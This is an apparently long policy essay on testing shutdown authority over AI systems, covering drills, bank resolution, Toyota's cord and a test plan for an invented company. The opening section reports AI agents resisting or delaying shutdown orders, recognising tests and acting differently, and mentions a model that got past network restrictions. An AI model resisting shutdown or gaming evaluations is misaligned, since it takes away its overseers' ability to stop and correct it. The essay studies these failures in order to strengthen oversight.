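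In the developers' sessions, about 61 percent of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the order was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown, then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted". In another test, it took the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most agents that failed to stop kept working without openly refusing, so a monitor that detected only refusals would have missed them.

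### What a passed shutdown test can show

A model that passes one of these tests has said, in that situation, that it will stop after being ordered to. Biyani and colleagues blocked the agents' further commands and did not check whether any process had ended. They also note that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never giving the order. The tests gave agents ordinary tasks, so they do not show how a model would behave if it had picked up a harmful goal during training.

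Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored above 0.9 even before the order to stop appeared. The developers' sessions scored 0.43 before the order and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 the judges gave records of real use. The sessions were therefore hard to tell from real work. But the judges evidently found the question difficult, and their answers do not show what the tested models had noticed.

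A long run of passes can be nearly worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested. If 1,000 tests find no resistance, the true rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, by a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of tests. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always obeys in those, only the other 100 show how it would behave in a real emergency, so the limit rises to 3 percent. If it recognises every test, it could pass all 1,000 and still resist every real order, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

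Recognizing a test may also make a model look less safe. In the first version of Google DeepMind's test, Gemini's reasoning in a third of its failures included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the user warned it that a shutdown might come, Gemini failed much less often, but its reasoning included this possibility in 89 percent of the remaining failures. Some of its resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve what it took to be a puzzle. A failed test still shows that a model can resist, but the researchers need to read its reasoning to say much about why.

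Tests that insert the order to stop into fresh records of real work should be harder for a model to recognise than standard puzzles, and Biyani and colleagues' method makes them easy to produce. Even so, an operator would be unwise to rely only on a model's record of obedience. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, blocks further output from a job whether or not the model agrees to stop. A model could still affect such a stop by misleading the people who decide when to use or lift it. None of these experiments measured how well a model could do that.

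## What drills can and cannot show

Shutdown tests measure whether AI models will obey an order to stop. They don't test the people who have to give the order, carry it out and keep it in force while others complain. Companies and governments that prepare for floods or bank failures do rehearse those steps, with mixed results.

### Five kinds of test

Suppose the inspectors in the solvent-factory example want to know in advance whether they could close the plant. They could find out in several ways:

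- In a *component test*, an engineer tries one part, such as the main switch.
- In an *end-to-end test*, engineers run the whole sequence, from the pressure sensor's signal to a cold reactor.
- In a *tabletop exercise*, the inspector, the plant manager and the minister's staff discuss what each of them would do.
- In a *live drill*, the inspector orders a closure and the staff really shut the plant, with or without advance notice.
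- In *routine small-scale use*, inspectors close single machines whenever they find a real fault.

| | Can the holder give the order? | Will the executor carry it out? | Will the target obey? | Will the stop last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | No evidence | Shows whether one part works | No evidence | No evidence |
| End-to-end test | No evidence | Shows whether the equipment works together | Some evidence, if the target is a machine | No evidence |
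| Tabletop exercise | Shows whether people know who decides and how to reach them | Only what people say they would do | Only what people say they would do | Can identify likely objectors |
| Live drill | Good evidence, especially without notice | Good evidence | Good evidence, unless the target knows it is a drill | Only until the drill ends |
| Routine small-scale use | Good evidence | Good evidence | Good evidence for small stops | Good evidence for small stops, weak for large ones |

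The last column, the one that matters for first-use collapse, is the weakest. A factory owner who would phone the minister about an indefinite closure has no reason to phone about a drill closure that ends at four o'clock. At a tabletop exercise, the minister can promise to support the inspector without risking anything. In the earlier game, C is the cost of holding firm. It is close to zero in a drill, so holding firm there is poor evidence that the same would happen when C is large.

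A drill that everyone believed was real would be better evidence, but it would often be indefensible. For example, inspectors can't let four hundred workers believe for a week that they have lost their jobs, and OpenAI's directors could not have pretended to dismiss Altman to see who would resign.

### Google's disaster tests

Since 2006 Google has run company-wide exercises called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in which staff deliberately break or disconnect real systems. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described it in the magazine *ACM Queue* in 2012. Many of the faults the drills exposed had little to do with computers. In one early drill, only one employee found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people tried to join, and Google learned that the line held only 40. On another call, somebody put the line on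 hold, and the hold music played to everyone else.

In another test, a data centre ran on its backup generators through a simulated power cut and needed more fuel. The person in charge could not find the procedure for emergency spending, so he found a colleague willing to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card. The generators worked, so testing them alone would not have revealed this problem.

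Live drills can also cause the failures they are meant to reveal. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find services that relied on it without their knowledge. Within minutes, staff and outside users lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test, but their procedure for undoing the block, which they had never tested, didn't work. They needed about an hour to restore full access another way. An official who is unsure whether a system will come back on has a good reason not to switch it off, so a stop authority also needs a tested restart procedure.

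The same book describes planned outages of Chubby, a service that many Google programs use to coordinate their work. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers had started building programs that could not run without it. If it now goes a whole quarter with too few real failures, its engineers take it down on purpose. These outages measure whether Google can stop Chubby, and they also force other teams to prepare for losing it. Drills of this kind lower C because fewer teams will be desperate to get the service back when it stops for a serious reason.

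Google faces easier conditions than most holders of a stop authority. The people who order a test, carry it out and suffer from it all work for one company, whose managers support the programme. Nobody gains much by resisting a test, and anyone who sees real damage can call it off. The accounts of these tests also come from Google's own staff, who naturally chose instructive ones.

### Toyota's cord

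On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the line. A light comes on, a tune plays and the team leader walks over. The car keeps moving to the end of that work area, and that section of the line stops only if the two of them have not fixed the problem by then. Spare cars between sections let the neighbouring sections keep running for several minutes. Most pulls therefore don't stop any part of the line, and pulling the cord by mistake costs the company very little.

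Workers pull the cord so often that managers can notice a change in its use while the change is still small. In *Toyota Kata* (2009), the management researcher Mike Rother describes a plant where pulls fell from about 1,000 a shift to 700. The plant's president called the staff together because he suspected that they were hiding problems, though most managers would have welcomed the drop.

Toyota's experience in California suggests that the same people can learn to stop a line they once feared to stop. At General Motors' plant in Fremont, managers expected the line to keep moving whatever happened, and its cars were notoriously bad. The plant closed in 1982. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984 with many of the same workers and gave them cords to stop the line. Its cars were soon nearly as good as those from Toyota's plants in Japan. The new managers also changed much else,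 so the improvement can't be attributed to the cords alone.

But the habit of making small stops does not guarantee that a company will make a large one. In 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled American customers about two defects that could make its cars accelerate unintentionally, and it agreed to pay $1.2 billion. Its workers pulled the cord a thousand times a shift, but each pull stopped part of the line for only a minute or two. That had not prepared anyone to recall millions of cars, at great expense and with some damage to the company's reputation. Russia's Constitutional Court had a similar problem when it moved from minor rulings to the question of removing a president.

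### The plan that Switzerland did not use

Bank regulators have probably put more work into planning for an unpopular stop than anyone else. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave them a power called *resolution* for dealing with failing banks. In one version, the regulator takes control on a Friday night, wipes out the shareholders and turns some of the bank's bonds into new shares. The bank then opens on Monday with enough capital and different owners.

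Since 2014, senior American and British officials have held joint exercises on handling the failure of a global bank, and euro-area officials later joined them. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had its own crisis group, in which Swiss regulators prepared with their American and British counterparts. The regulators had a written plan for resolving the bank.

In March 2023, as customers were pulling their money out of Credit Suisse, the Swiss authorities did not use the plan. On Sunday 19 March they announced that its rival UBS would buy it for 3 billion francs, with help from emergency decrees, a state guarantee and very large central-bank loans. The regulator also cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, so some of its creditors did lose money.

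The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Silicon Valley Bank had failed in the United States nine days earlier, and the Swiss authorities feared that resolving a global bank would frighten depositors elsewhere. They also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse on Monday just because it had more capital.

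The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reviewed the case that October. It concluded that years of preparation had made resolution a workable alternative. But it also found that turning bonds into shares raised problems under American securities law, because many bondholders were in the United States, and that Switzerland had no permanent law letting the state guarantee loans to a bank in resolution. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2024, put most of the blame on the bank's managers. It also criticised the government for being slow to propose that law, and said that Ueli Maurer, the previous finance minister, had told his colleagues too little about the bank's condition in late 2022.

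Planning had dealt fairly well with whether officials could give the order and less well with whether they could carry it out, but it couldn't settle whether they would want to. The Board's kinder reading is that a usable plan gave the government a fallback if UBS had walked away. That is valuable, but the Board helped to design the resolution system and so has an interest in that reading. The holder of the power still considered a drastic stop it had spent years preparing and chose something else. A regulator can rehearse every step of a plan without learning whether ministers will trust it on a Sunday night with the markets about to open.

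### When a drill does harm

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The Federal Communications Commission later found that the recording he played began and ended with the word "exercise", but also included the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer, who later said he had believed the attack was real, opened a menu that held both test and live alerts. He chose the live one and clicked through the confirmation prompt, which sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state.

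The agency realised its mistake within minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, leaving a million and a half people terrified in the meantime. It had no message prepared for a false alarm, and staff were unsure whether they needed federal approval to send one. As at Google, nobody had rehearsed how to recover from a drill that went wrong. The drill did expose serious faults, including that one person could alert the whole state, and the agency then required two people.

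Staff who have been through many drills may also make the opposite mistake, taking a real order for another drill and responding too slowly. The closest evidence comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in American areas where a higher share of warnings were false. A typical-sized increase in that share (one standard deviation) went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Announced drills ought to do less harm than false warnings because they don't deceive anyone, but unannounced drills are closer to the tornado case.

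Organisers can also arrange for a drill to succeed. In 2002 the US military held a huge war game, Millennium Challenge, in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and sank sixteen American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet, restricted what he could do and carried on until the American side won. They had an excuse, since thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings that needed the fleet. But Van Riper left his command in protest, and some officials later presented the result as support for the military's new methods.

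A company could, without any bad intention, make a shutdown drill too easy by holding it on a quiet night with its best engineers already at their desks. It would learn only that the switch works under those conditions.

### What AI companies have rehearsed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies which emergency measures they had in place. Its *Survey Responses* (2025) gives the answers of three. The Chinese company Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI both reported that, within the past year, they had tested returning a model to an earlier version worldwide and restricting abilities such as web browsing. Zhipu also reported having a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Neither company ticked the box for a full live drill.

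OpenAI answered in its own words, describing formal plans for incidents and pointing to a real case, its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. The withdrawal is better evidence of OpenAI's ability to give such an order and carry it out than a drill would be. But hardly anyone had a reason to resist it, because users still had the previous version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT a few months later, many users objected, and within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Replacing GPT-4o was a business decision rather than a safety stop, but the reversal shows how quickly people who are attached to a model can get it restored.

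By November 2025 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had apparently gone further. Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) credits it with at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the previous twelve months. That phrase could mean a rehearsal with the real controls or a discussion around a table, so it is unclear whether anyone switched anything off. Z.ai had not published its emergency plan. The survey's standard was also undemanding. It allowed twelve hours for a rollback, while the model that got past OpenAI's network restrictions in September 2026 reached an outside chatbot within minutes. A rollback is also more a replacement than a stop, because it leaves customers with an older model running.

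Published safety policies would give the organisers of a drill little to rehearse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve of them and found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. A tabletop exercise would quickly expose this unclear authority, because participants would need to know who was in charge.

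The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared the policies of nine companies. Meta promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including that they accept shutdown, and to report how well they follow it. DeepSeek had no published policy, but it had signed an industry commitment to set up emergency procedures and make clear who is responsible for what. OpenAI had no written requirement to tell any outside body if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. A government that wanted to rehearse with OpenAI therefore could not count on the company's policy to require OpenAI to notify it.

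The companies have learned more from real incidents. Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A tabletop exercise on the same scenario would have been much less disruptive, but it might not have persuaded him to stop anything.

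### Government plans

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. CISA, the agency that would run shutdowns under the AI Kill Switch Act, brought together more than 50 specialists for the four-hour exercise and held a second that September. Participants practised sharing information about attacks, which officials would need to do before any shutdown, but the exercises were not about ordering a company to turn off a model.

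In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for comprehensive emergency protocols because failures of advanced AI could spread through essential services and the networks that connect them. RAND has also run tabletop exercises in which people playing senior American officials faced a large cyberattack by AI agents. The players struggled to settle on a response when they did not know who or what was behind the attack.

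*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a response plan that separates *containment*, which halts the system by cutting off computers, networks or power, from *threat neutralization*, which removes the danger. Gruetzemacher writes that if officials lift containment before neutralising the threat, they are back where they started. A stop authority that collapses on first use does this damage. Neutralising a hostile system could be slow, because it might have left dormant copies on other machines or might persuade people to let it continue. A drill with a fixed end misses this stage unless the organisers hide something for the responders to find.

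Gruetzemacher also argues that officials are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the country can get through it, so he recommends backup supplies of food, medicine and power. Google had the same reason for its Chubby outages, on a smaller scale. He thinks governments could set up automatic circuit breakers for accidental failures now, with little political difficulty. That may be optimistic, since China's stock-market breaker was also easy to set up and lasted four days.

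China has written more of its planning into official documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents at generative AI services into ten types and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare, monitor, respond and recover, then assess their response. China has used the same four phases for floods and epidemics, so officials already know them.

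Zhang and colleagues caution that much of the technical work remains to be done, and that China's rules mostly target harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. They propose requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. That priority is sensible, but a stop authority is like a fire escape, and people usually discover that a fire escape is blocked when they try to use it.

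### Tools for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Reuters counted more than 1,100 signatures that day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,200 a day later, including some from senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems carry out AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

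The signatories of the frontier lab employee open letter wanted the option to slow down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praised this distinction for letting people sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was due. The post also quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility. He objected that the letter understates the danger and that security measures would be useless against a self-improving machine.

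The statement is short and leaves out how to test the tools. A joint slowdown would need somebody able to declare it, companies willing to follow it, and outsiders able to tell whether they have. A small trial could test the outsiders at modest cost. Every company except one would pause one kind of training run for a day, and that one would secretly keep a run going, by agreement with the organisers, to see whether the inspectors could detect it. The trial would still be poor evidence of whether the companies would hold back for six months with a lot of money at stake.

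The boldest proposal for a drill, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* by the campaign group ControlAI, is to shut down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punish companies that do not comply. The paper compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour.

A shutdown of ten minutes a year is well within the roughly 53 minutes that a service can be down while still meeting a promise of 99.99 percent availability. Governments would learn whether they could reach every company and whether every company would obey. Hospitals and banks would find out what they depend on, and many would presumably arrange a backup before the next drill, which would make a longer shutdown easier to sustain.

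The risks resemble those of Google's database test. Services might fail to restart or become overloaded when every customer reconnected at once, and attackers would know exactly when defenders had lost their AI tools. Starting with one company or region would limit the damage. A fixed timetable would also make the drill easier to pass, because engineers could prepare for weeks and a model that recognised the drill could wait out the five minutes.

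The drill would cover only services that companies offer to others. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so they could have kept working for the full five minutes.

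## A test plan for a stop authority

The holder of a stop authority needs several tests, because no single drill answers all four questions about it. The following plan sets out those tests for an invented AI company. It draws on evidence about boards, drills and shutdown systems, but it is not an established standard, and a real company might reasonably choose different pass marks. An official standard may come later. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill from September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards would presumably cover the machines better than the people who hold the authority to stop them.

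Fenwick, the invented company, has 900 employees, rents its computers from two cloud suppliers and depends on three large investors. Any three of the five members of its safety committee may halt a training run or a release, but the committee has never done so.

| Question | Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the committee give the order? | A legal opinion and an unannounced call to the members | Whose consent the order needs; time to a valid vote | Nobody else's consent; three votes within four hours |
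| Will staff carry it out? | An unannounced halt of a real but non-critical job | Time until the job's output stops; copies still running | One minute from the operator's command, 30 minutes from the vote, no copies |
| Will the people affected comply? | Written commitments from executives, cloud suppliers and major investors | Who signs, and with what exceptions | Everyone the stop depends on signs, with no exception for high costs |
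| Will the stop last? | A team with five days to get it reversed, on paper, by lawful means | Ways to end the stop without answering the reason for it | A second team finds none after the rules have changed |

### Giving the order

A firm that does no other work for Fenwick's managers should write the legal opinion. The firm should say whether a halt needs anyone's consent, who can lift it, and whether the board can dismiss committee members during it. It should also say whether the power covers models that customers already use, because a power to halt "a release" might be useless if a model turns out to be very dangerous after release. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) found very little public work on what a developer should do in that situation.

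The opinion should also separate what the company has promised from what the committee can enforce. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, although the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy.

For the timed call, Fenwick's company secretary rings the members on a Saturday evening and says at once that this is an exercise. The members confirm who is calling, read two pages of invented evidence and vote. If each member has a 70 percent chance of answering in time, at least three of the five will answer about 84 percent of the time. If Fenwick appoints two deputies who can vote when members are missing, the figure rises to about 97 percent. Both figures hold only if people are unavailable for unrelated reasons, so the members should not all fly to the same conference.

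### Carrying it out

The organisers choose a real training job that Fenwick can interrupt without serious disruption, such as a small model for searching its own documents. The job should use the same machines and control software as the company's largest runs, so that the test covers the systems those runs depend on. The committee approves the test in advance, but the staff on duty don't know about it. They receive a written order, check that it is genuine and stop the job. An observer can call off the test if anything else breaks.

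The one-minute mark is slightly looser than the 35 seconds OpenAI gives for its Control Room. Fenwick also times the human steps between the vote and the operator's command. Engineers then look for copies that are still running and test whether they can restart the job.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. Fenwick needs to test a stop at each stage, because each involves different staff and software. At the public stage, Fenwick could withdraw a little-used feature for an hour. It should repeat the tests every quarter and after any major change to the software.

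A passed test is weak evidence of the staff's loyalty, because nobody's career depends on a document-search model.

### Getting promises in writing

The committee asks executives to promise that they will pass on a halt order within the hour and take any objection to an outside reviewer. It asks the cloud suppliers to cut off a halted computing job when it orders them to, even if Fenwick's managers tell them not to. Investors promise that, for thirty days, they will not make funding conditional on ending the halt or offer jobs to the staff it affects. The ban on job offers is there because of Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

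Some of these promises would be hard to enforce. Courts will not normally force an executive to stay in a job, and California courts mostly refuse to enforce bans on joining a rival. A cloud supplier would want protection against a lawsuit from Fenwick's managers. The lawyers should mark each promise as either binding or a statement of intent.

An investor's refusal to promise restraint is more informative than a signed promise. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports a 47.6 percent gap in exercise studies between intending to be active and being active, but very few people exercised without intending to. Similarly, an investor that refuses in a quiet month is unlikely to show restraint in a crisis, so the committee should plan for its opposition.

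### What the promises are worth

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, conclude from a large body of research that people act on their intentions about half the time. If a stop depended on four people who each independently kept their word half the time, all four would do so in about 6 percent of cases. That figure is probably too low for Fenwick, because much of the research concerns health and other personal goals, which people can abandon without being sued.

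One of the causes does apply to Fenwick. People who set goals while calm often fail to allow for how they will feel under pressure, a failure psychologists call the cold-to-hot empathy gap. People also misjudge how they would respond to authority. In an experiment with 149 participants, 77 percent went along with an unethical request from the experimenter, but only 4 percent of a separate group expected to do so. An engineer who says she would follow the committee's order against her chief executive's wishes may be sincerely mistaken.

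The same research suggests how to get more reliable promises. Intentions that stay the same over time predict behaviour best, so Fenwick asks everyone to sign again after three months and looks into any new reservations. If-then plans also work better than general intentions. Across 94 studies, they improved people's success by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Fenwick's head of infrastructure should therefore sign something like "If a valid halt order arrives, I will stop the job first and object afterwards", rather than a general promise to support safety. Sheeran and Webb also describe evidence that publicity can backfire. People may follow through less when others have noticed an intention that flatters their self-image, because they feel they have already earned the credit.

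Some signatories may not believe what they sign. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the social rewards of a public position, which grow as more people share it, against the discomfort of hiding a private view. A small event can persuade a few people to speak out, which makes it easier for others to join. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the shah's position very secure. The following spring, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed.

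Suppose ten senior managers at Fenwick have all signed, but each would oppose a halt once enough colleagues did. Two of them need one colleague to go first, and the other eight need two, three, four and so on up to nine. Nobody objects first, so the committee sees ten supporters. Then one of the first two gets a job offer from a rival and decides to object alone. The other joins him, which is enough for the manager who needs two, and soon all ten oppose the halt. If the manager who needed two colleagues had needed three, the revolt would have ended with two people, but the committee would have seen the same ten signatures beforehand.

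An anonymous survey would reveal some of the hidden opposition, but people may not know how many colleagues it would take to change their minds. Macy and Evtushenko note that researchers have applied related models to audience booing and failed share offerings, among other subjects, but a theory that explains such events afterwards may not help predict the next one. The lesson for Fenwick is to find out whose departure would encourage others, and to show that person the evidence before announcing a halt. The effect can also help the committee, because respected researchers who back the halt in the first hour make it easier for quieter supporters to speak up.

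### Five days to get it reversed

For the endurance test, the organisers write a scenario in which the committee has halted Fenwick's largest training run. A team of about six people, including a lawyer, an engineer and someone who has worked for an investor, has five days to get the halt lifted without fixing the problem that prompted it. The team may use any lawful means, but only on paper, and may not contact anyone outside the exercise. Other participants play the committee, board, staff and main customers, and respond to each move.

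The team might find these routes:

| Route | Change to close or narrow it |
|---|---|
| The board abolishes the committee by a simple majority | Changes to the committee's powers take 60 days and do not affect a halt already in force |
| Managers rename the training run an "evaluation" | The order identifies the model and its computing power, whatever the job is called |
| Managers write a new safety standard and announce that they have met it | An outside reviewer decides whether anyone has answered the reason for the halt |
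| An investor sets up a company to hire the staff | Future funding agreements forbid this during a halt |
| A hospital customer goes to court because its software would stop working | Fenwick arranges a fallback service in advance |

After Fenwick changes its rules, a new team tries again to end the halt. Fenwick passes if the team cannot do so before the halt's review date. Ending the halt early by addressing the reason for it does not count as a failure.

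### Do role-plays predict real decisions?

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested role-play against six real disputes, including a nurses' strike and a drug company's conflict with its customers. Participants read a description and chose the likely decision from a list. Groups who acted out the dispute matched the real decision 64 percent of the time. Game theorists managed 37 percent and people using their own judgement 28 percent, about as good as guessing. In a follow-up with eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research, Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, found that role-play was right 62 percent of the time and game theorists 31 percent. (This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the game with B, C and F, either.)

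The players need to interact. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) found that thinking hard about the other parties' roles did not improve forecasts, whereas groups who played the roles together were right 60 percent of the time. A consultant's memo on how investors might respond would therefore be a poor substitute for role-playing. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) adds that players should somewhat resemble the people they represent and read about their role before reading about the dispute.

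These results are encouraging, but role-play's accuracy in the 2002 study ranged from 29 percent for an artists' protest to 82 percent for the nurses' dispute. None of the six cases was a military war game or a shutdown of an AI model. The players also chose from a list that contained the real decision. Fenwick's opponents could do something nobody had listed, as Microsoft did when it created a subsidiary for OpenAI's staff over a weekend.

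The endurance test is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at predicting whether a halt will last. If the team discovers that the board can abolish the committee overnight, a lawyer can confirm it, even if the acting was unrealistic. But a team that finds no weaknesses may just not have thought of the ones that exist.

Organisers also have to believe unwelcome results. Before New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, acted out how the new companies would behave. The result differed so much from their expectations that they ignored it. A manager there later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

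### Preparations that change the outcome

A test only measures Fenwick's chances, but some of the preparations for it also improve them. In the earlier game, cutting the cost of the fight from 18 to 13 would make the holder stand firm.

The committee can draft its reasons for a stop in advance. It can keep a file of evidence on each large run and a template statement, so that staff get a proper explanation within a few hours of a stop. The organisers can test a draft statement by showing it to employees who know nothing about the case and asking them what the committee thinks is wrong. Good reasons may not keep staff on the committee's side, but they give people something to weigh against their colleagues' anger.

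An outside reviewer can examine evidence that the committee can't publish. Fenwick should choose one now, check for conflicts of interest and agree on a limit of ten days for the first report. The review of Altman's dismissal took three months. A short exercise with old evidence would show whether ten days is realistic.

Customers need an alternative during a halt. McEachran advises organisations to plan for an AI shutdown, and Fenwick can make that planning much easier. It lists the customers a halt would hurt most, keeps an older model ready with enough computing power to serve them, and writes the switch into their contracts. Once a quarter, with their agreement, it moves some of them to the older model for an hour. Fenwick passes if the hospitals can do their essential work on it. The older model is unsuitable if it shares the fault that led to the halt, so a few customers may need another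 company's model or a way of working without AI.

A release is much easier to halt before it happens. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers missed out on an improvement they had hoped for, but they didn't lose any service they were already using. Fenwick's committee should therefore examine the evidence most closely just before a release.

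The committee also needs a named successor for anyone whose refusal could end the halt, especially the chief executive and the head of infrastructure. Each successor should agree in writing to take over and to defend the decision to staff. OpenAI's directors never got Mira Murati to promise that she would defend their decision. Fenwick should not ask a successor to denounce a particular boss in advance, because the request would be unfair and would probably leak.

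Finally, every halt should have a review date, say two weeks away. A halt "until further notice" is harder for staff and investors to wait out. On the review date, the committee must publish its progress and decide whether to continue the halt, which should not lapse automatically.

### What the tests cost

The endurance team's report would show how to defeat the committee, so only the committee, its lawyers and the reviewer should see the whole report until Fenwick has closed the routes it describes. The reviewer can tell the board and the public which tests took place and whether Fenwick passed. Choosing the players also involves a trade-off, because a real investor would be the most realistic but might later use what he learned.

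Small halts are cheap. If computing costs $2 per chip per hour, stopping a job on 1,000 chips for six hours wastes $12,000, while leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks wastes about $67 million. Fenwick should not spend that much on a drill. Even a real halt doesn't have to leave every machine idle. TechSpot reported that while OpenAI's largest run was on hold in August 2026, the company continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to test its safeguards.

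Refusing to halt also has drawbacks. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Axios listed four people who had worked on safety or ethics at OpenAI and had recently left.

A failed test can weaken the committee. If executives hear that it could not gather three votes on a Saturday, they will think it less likely to win a real fight. If an investor refuses to sign, the others may ask why they should. Asking for promises also warns opponents that the committee is considering using its power, and gives them time to weaken it.

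Fenwick can reduce this risk by getting the legal opinion first, then protecting the committee's powers against sudden changes, and only then asking for promises. It should set the date of each retest in advance, so that people see a failure as a fault to be repaired. Some risk remains, but if news of one missed telephone call could ruin the committee's authority, that authority would probably not have survived a real halt.

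### Changes for a regulator

A regulator's power comes from a statute, so its legal opinion should cover how a court would treat the first order. The official who signs orders and their deputies receive the timed call and practise with a nearly finished order. Someone also has to check that the order would reach whoever controls the machines, possibly a cloud supplier.

The regulator may have no right to interrupt a company's work for a drill. It can ask a company to volunteer a job for one, or ask lawmakers for the power to hold drills and a duty to compensate companies for any damage. It can also go further than Fenwick by requiring hospitals and power companies to have a fallback service.

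The regulator needs promises from its own government more than from the company it orders to stop, because the law already obliges the company to obey. Ministers could agree to put any request to lift an order in writing and to publish it within a week. Each incoming minister should sign the same agreement, since a predecessor's promise will do very little to bind them.

In the endurance test, the team plays foreign governments, angry customers, and the company's lobbyists and lawyers. It looks for ways to get the stop lifted through a minister's phone call, a threat to the regulator's budget or a quick change in the law. An appeal that a court decides on the evidence would not count as a failure. The regulator may find it harder than a company to keep the results secret, because freedom-of-information laws could force it to release them.

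A regulator that oversees many companies can also learn from small real orders, such as suspending one feature of one model until the company fixes it, because these give the company a reason to ask the minister to intervene.
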